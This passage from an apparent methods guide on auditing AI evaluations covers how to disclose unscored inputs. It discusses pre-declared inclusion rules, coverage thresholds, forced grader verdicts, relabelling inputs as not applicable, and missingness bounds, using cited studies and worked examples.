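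There is no sign that Pan and Wang picked the amendment to help Claude. It lowered Claude's rate from 94.1% to 90.0% and kept a failed rerun when a successful one was available, and they report the amended rate beside the original. They disclose that the amendment came after the results, so readers have to take the reason for it on trust. Pan and Wang recommend that future tests declare their rules for including runs before anyone executes the runs.

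A date on a document may not be enough to show that a rule was written before scoring began. Kwon had written rules for judging the outside tool's output, including one that kept the empty runs in the denominator, and had sealed the document with a digital fingerprint. But the last seal dates from 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when the scoring model had already finished seven of the eight batches. Two earlier versions can't be recovered, so Kwon can't show what changed and doesn't claim that the rules were fixed in advance. Saving a dated copy of every version with someone outside the project would have shown whether they were.

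Pass thresholds need the same protection. Epstein raised his from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, because he considered a one-in-ten error rate too high for clinical rules. He discloses this, and the change didn't affect the current verdict because the leading model's result is undecided at either level. With different scores, it could easily have changed the verdict.

Auditors can't foresee every fault. A rule that turns out to be wrong has to change, because keeping it would also mislead readers. The report should then give the old figure, the new figure, the date and the reason for the change.

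### Withholding a rating when coverage is low

Some evaluators go further and withhold a rating when too few inputs have a verdict. For example, the merchant benchmark ranks a website only if its coverage reaches 90%. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues still publish the measurements for sites below that level, as an incomplete assessment. Otherwise, a merchant that expected a bad rank could escape notice by blocking the agent. The drawback of this threshold is that only 115 of 330 merchants (35%) had enough coverage to be ranked with at least one of the two agents.

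A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it takes no account of what the rating is for. The coverage an audit needs depends on the requirement it has to meet. Confirmed passes as a share of all applicable inputs equal the scoring coverage multiplied by the observed pass rate, so for the lower bound to meet a requirement *t* with an observed pass rate *s*:

minimum scoring coverage = *t* / *s*

If the observed pass rate is 95%, a buyer who requires 90% needs coverage of at least 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, to be sure that the tested inputs meet the requirement. The running example has coverage of only 90%, so it falls short. A claim that at least 99.9% of replies are harmless needs coverage of at least 99.9%, even if every scored reply is harmless. A general coverage threshold of 90% is therefore slightly too low for the buyer and far too low for the safety claim.

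The threshold also shouldn't hide a clear failure. The US rules on airborne particles, as reprinted by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, generally require 75% of the data for each quarter before an area can show that its air meets the standard, but they drop that requirement when less data establishes a violation beyond doubt. An auditor could do the same. If a buyer requires a 97% pass rate, the running example has failed on the tested inputs, because its pass rate can't exceed 95.5%. Withholding the rating because coverage is only 90% would benefit the developer by hiding that failure.

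A sensible rule would be to withhold a favourable rating if the unscored inputs could overturn it, and to publish an unfavourable rating if they couldn't. A fixed coverage threshold is still useful for leaderboards, which have no single requirement to test against.

Someone who relies on the rating, or who answers to people who do, should set the threshold. For a regulated product this is the regulator, for a purchase it is the buyer, and for a leaderboard it is the operator, who should set it before accepting submissions. A developer with 90% coverage has an incentive to set the threshold no higher than 90%. An auditor paid by the developer has a similar incentive and should not set the threshold alone.

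Nobody has yet shown which level works best, and experience with schools suggests that even a threshold set in law may need adjusting. Education Week (2004) reported that in March 2004 the US education secretary, Rod Paige, announced a change to the policy on the 95% participation rule and said he didn't think Congress had intended to be unreasonable. A public body made that change openly, which is easier to accept than a quiet change by the organisation being rated.

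### Forcing the grader to answer

If a report has to show its unscored inputs, an auditor can remove them by giving the grader no way to decline. The grader then gives arbitrary verdicts where it would have given none, and these are harder to spot. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five language models each compare 1,000 pairs of answers. With a basic prompt that offered no way to decline, the models chose a side every time. With two other prompting schemes that allowed "no selection", they declined in 71% to 94% of cases. The study treats declining as recognising that the answers are equal, so most of the forced choices reflected no real difference. The schemes may also differ in other ways, so the extra option may not explain the whole change.

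*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests models that grade replies about images, found much the same with numerical scores. It ran the same deliberately altered samples twice, first with the ordinary prompt, which called for a number on every sample, and then with one that also allowed "N/A". In the second run, two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL, answered "N/A" on nearly half of the samples in one category.

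However, forcing a grader to answer seems to do little harm when it would have given a verdict anyway. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) read forced verdicts from the probabilities that graders assigned to the permitted answers, and compared them with verdicts the same graders had written out. The two agreed in 96.96% of cases, and no grader's accuracy differed by more than one percentage point between them. But the comparison requires a written verdict, so it can't show how reliable a forced verdict is when the grader would have written nothing usable.

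In the running example, suppose the auditor forces verdicts on the 100 unscored inputs, and those verdicts are no better than coin flips. About 50 would pass. The report would show 905 passes out of 1,000, an interval from 88.5% to 92.2%, and full scoring coverage. The missingness bounds would shrink to a single point, even though the forced verdicts add no information about those 100 replies.

Coverage should not be rewarded for its own sake, because forcing a grader to give a verdict can hide inputs it could not score. Graders should have a "cannot determine" option, and the auditor should count how often they use it. An auditor who needs forced verdicts, for instance to save money, can say so and rerun a sample with the option. The share that the grader then declines is a rough estimate of how many unscored inputs the forced verdicts hid.

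### Moving inputs to "not applicable"

The planned count makes it easier to detect an auditor who improves coverage by relabelling unscored inputs as not applicable. If the auditor in the running example relabelled all 100 unscored inputs, the table would show 150 rather than 50 of the 1,050 planned inputs as not applicable. A reader who distrusted the label could treat all 150 as unscored, which gives bounds of 81.4% and 95.7% on the pass rate.

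Relabelling can happen without bad faith. In one of the design tasks from Pan and Wang, two agents received the same feedback from a client, who chose a design direction. One check was whether the agent then delivered six finished images. The grading model treated the client's choice as still pending for GPT-6 Astra, which had revised a single design board, so it marked the check as not applicable. It marked the same check as violated for Claude, which had delivered six images but labelled one of them provisional.

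Asking the grader for a reason isn't enough, because it had given one for its "not applicable" label. In that task, whether the check applied depended on the client's feedback, which was the same for both agents, so the label should have been the same too. Where possible, the auditor should decide whether a check applies from the input alone, before any system replies, and use that decision for every system. If the decision depends on the reply, a second person should check a sample of the labels without knowing which system each belongs to.

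### The burden on readers

More figures can make a report harder to use. A table with ten rows for each of 40 tests would make the few gaps that matter hard to find, and many readers will look only at the summary. The disclosure therefore has a short version and a longer one. In the running example, the summary sentence gives a handful of numbers instead of one, and an executive who remembers only "95%, but a tenth had no verdict" has understood the main point.

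A leaderboard, which has even less room, could print "95.0% (900 of 1,000 scored)" so that readers can calculate the bounds themselves. If several tests share the same rules for retries and unscored inputs, the report needs to state those rules only once, at the start. An auditor who has kept the logs can report all of this without collecting new data, although counting the unscored inputs by cause may take some work the first time.

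### When only a few inputs are unscored

A report may not need to give full detail about unscored inputs when there are very few of them. Suppose a system passes 950 inputs, fails 48, and has two unscored. Its pass rate for all 1,000 is between 95.0% and 95.2%. A buyer who requires 90% gains nothing from a breakdown of those two inputs by cause.

The test is whether the bounds could change the decision. EPA, the US environmental regulator, applies a test of this kind to incomplete records of fine particles. Its "data substitution tests" determine whether an incomplete result still counts as valid. When a year with missing data appears to meet the standard, EPA calculates a second value with maximum readings substituted for the missing ones. If the area would still meet the standard, the missing data can't have produced the favourable result.

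The auditor can use the missingness bounds to decide how much to report, which takes about a minute. If both bounds lead to the same decision, the count of unscored inputs is enough. Otherwise, the reader needs the full table, including the causes and the coverage of each subgroup. If the claim extends beyond the tested inputs, the auditor should widen the bounds to allow for sampling error before making this comparison.

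The two unscored inputs would fail this test in other circumstances. If a competing system passed 951 of 1,000, the unscored inputs could determine which system is better. If the claim were that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is harmful, two unscored replies would put it in doubt.

An auditor rarely knows every decision that a report will inform, so the report should always state the number of unscored inputs, even when it is zero. Without "0 unscored", readers can't tell whether every input got a verdict or nobody counted the ones that didn't.
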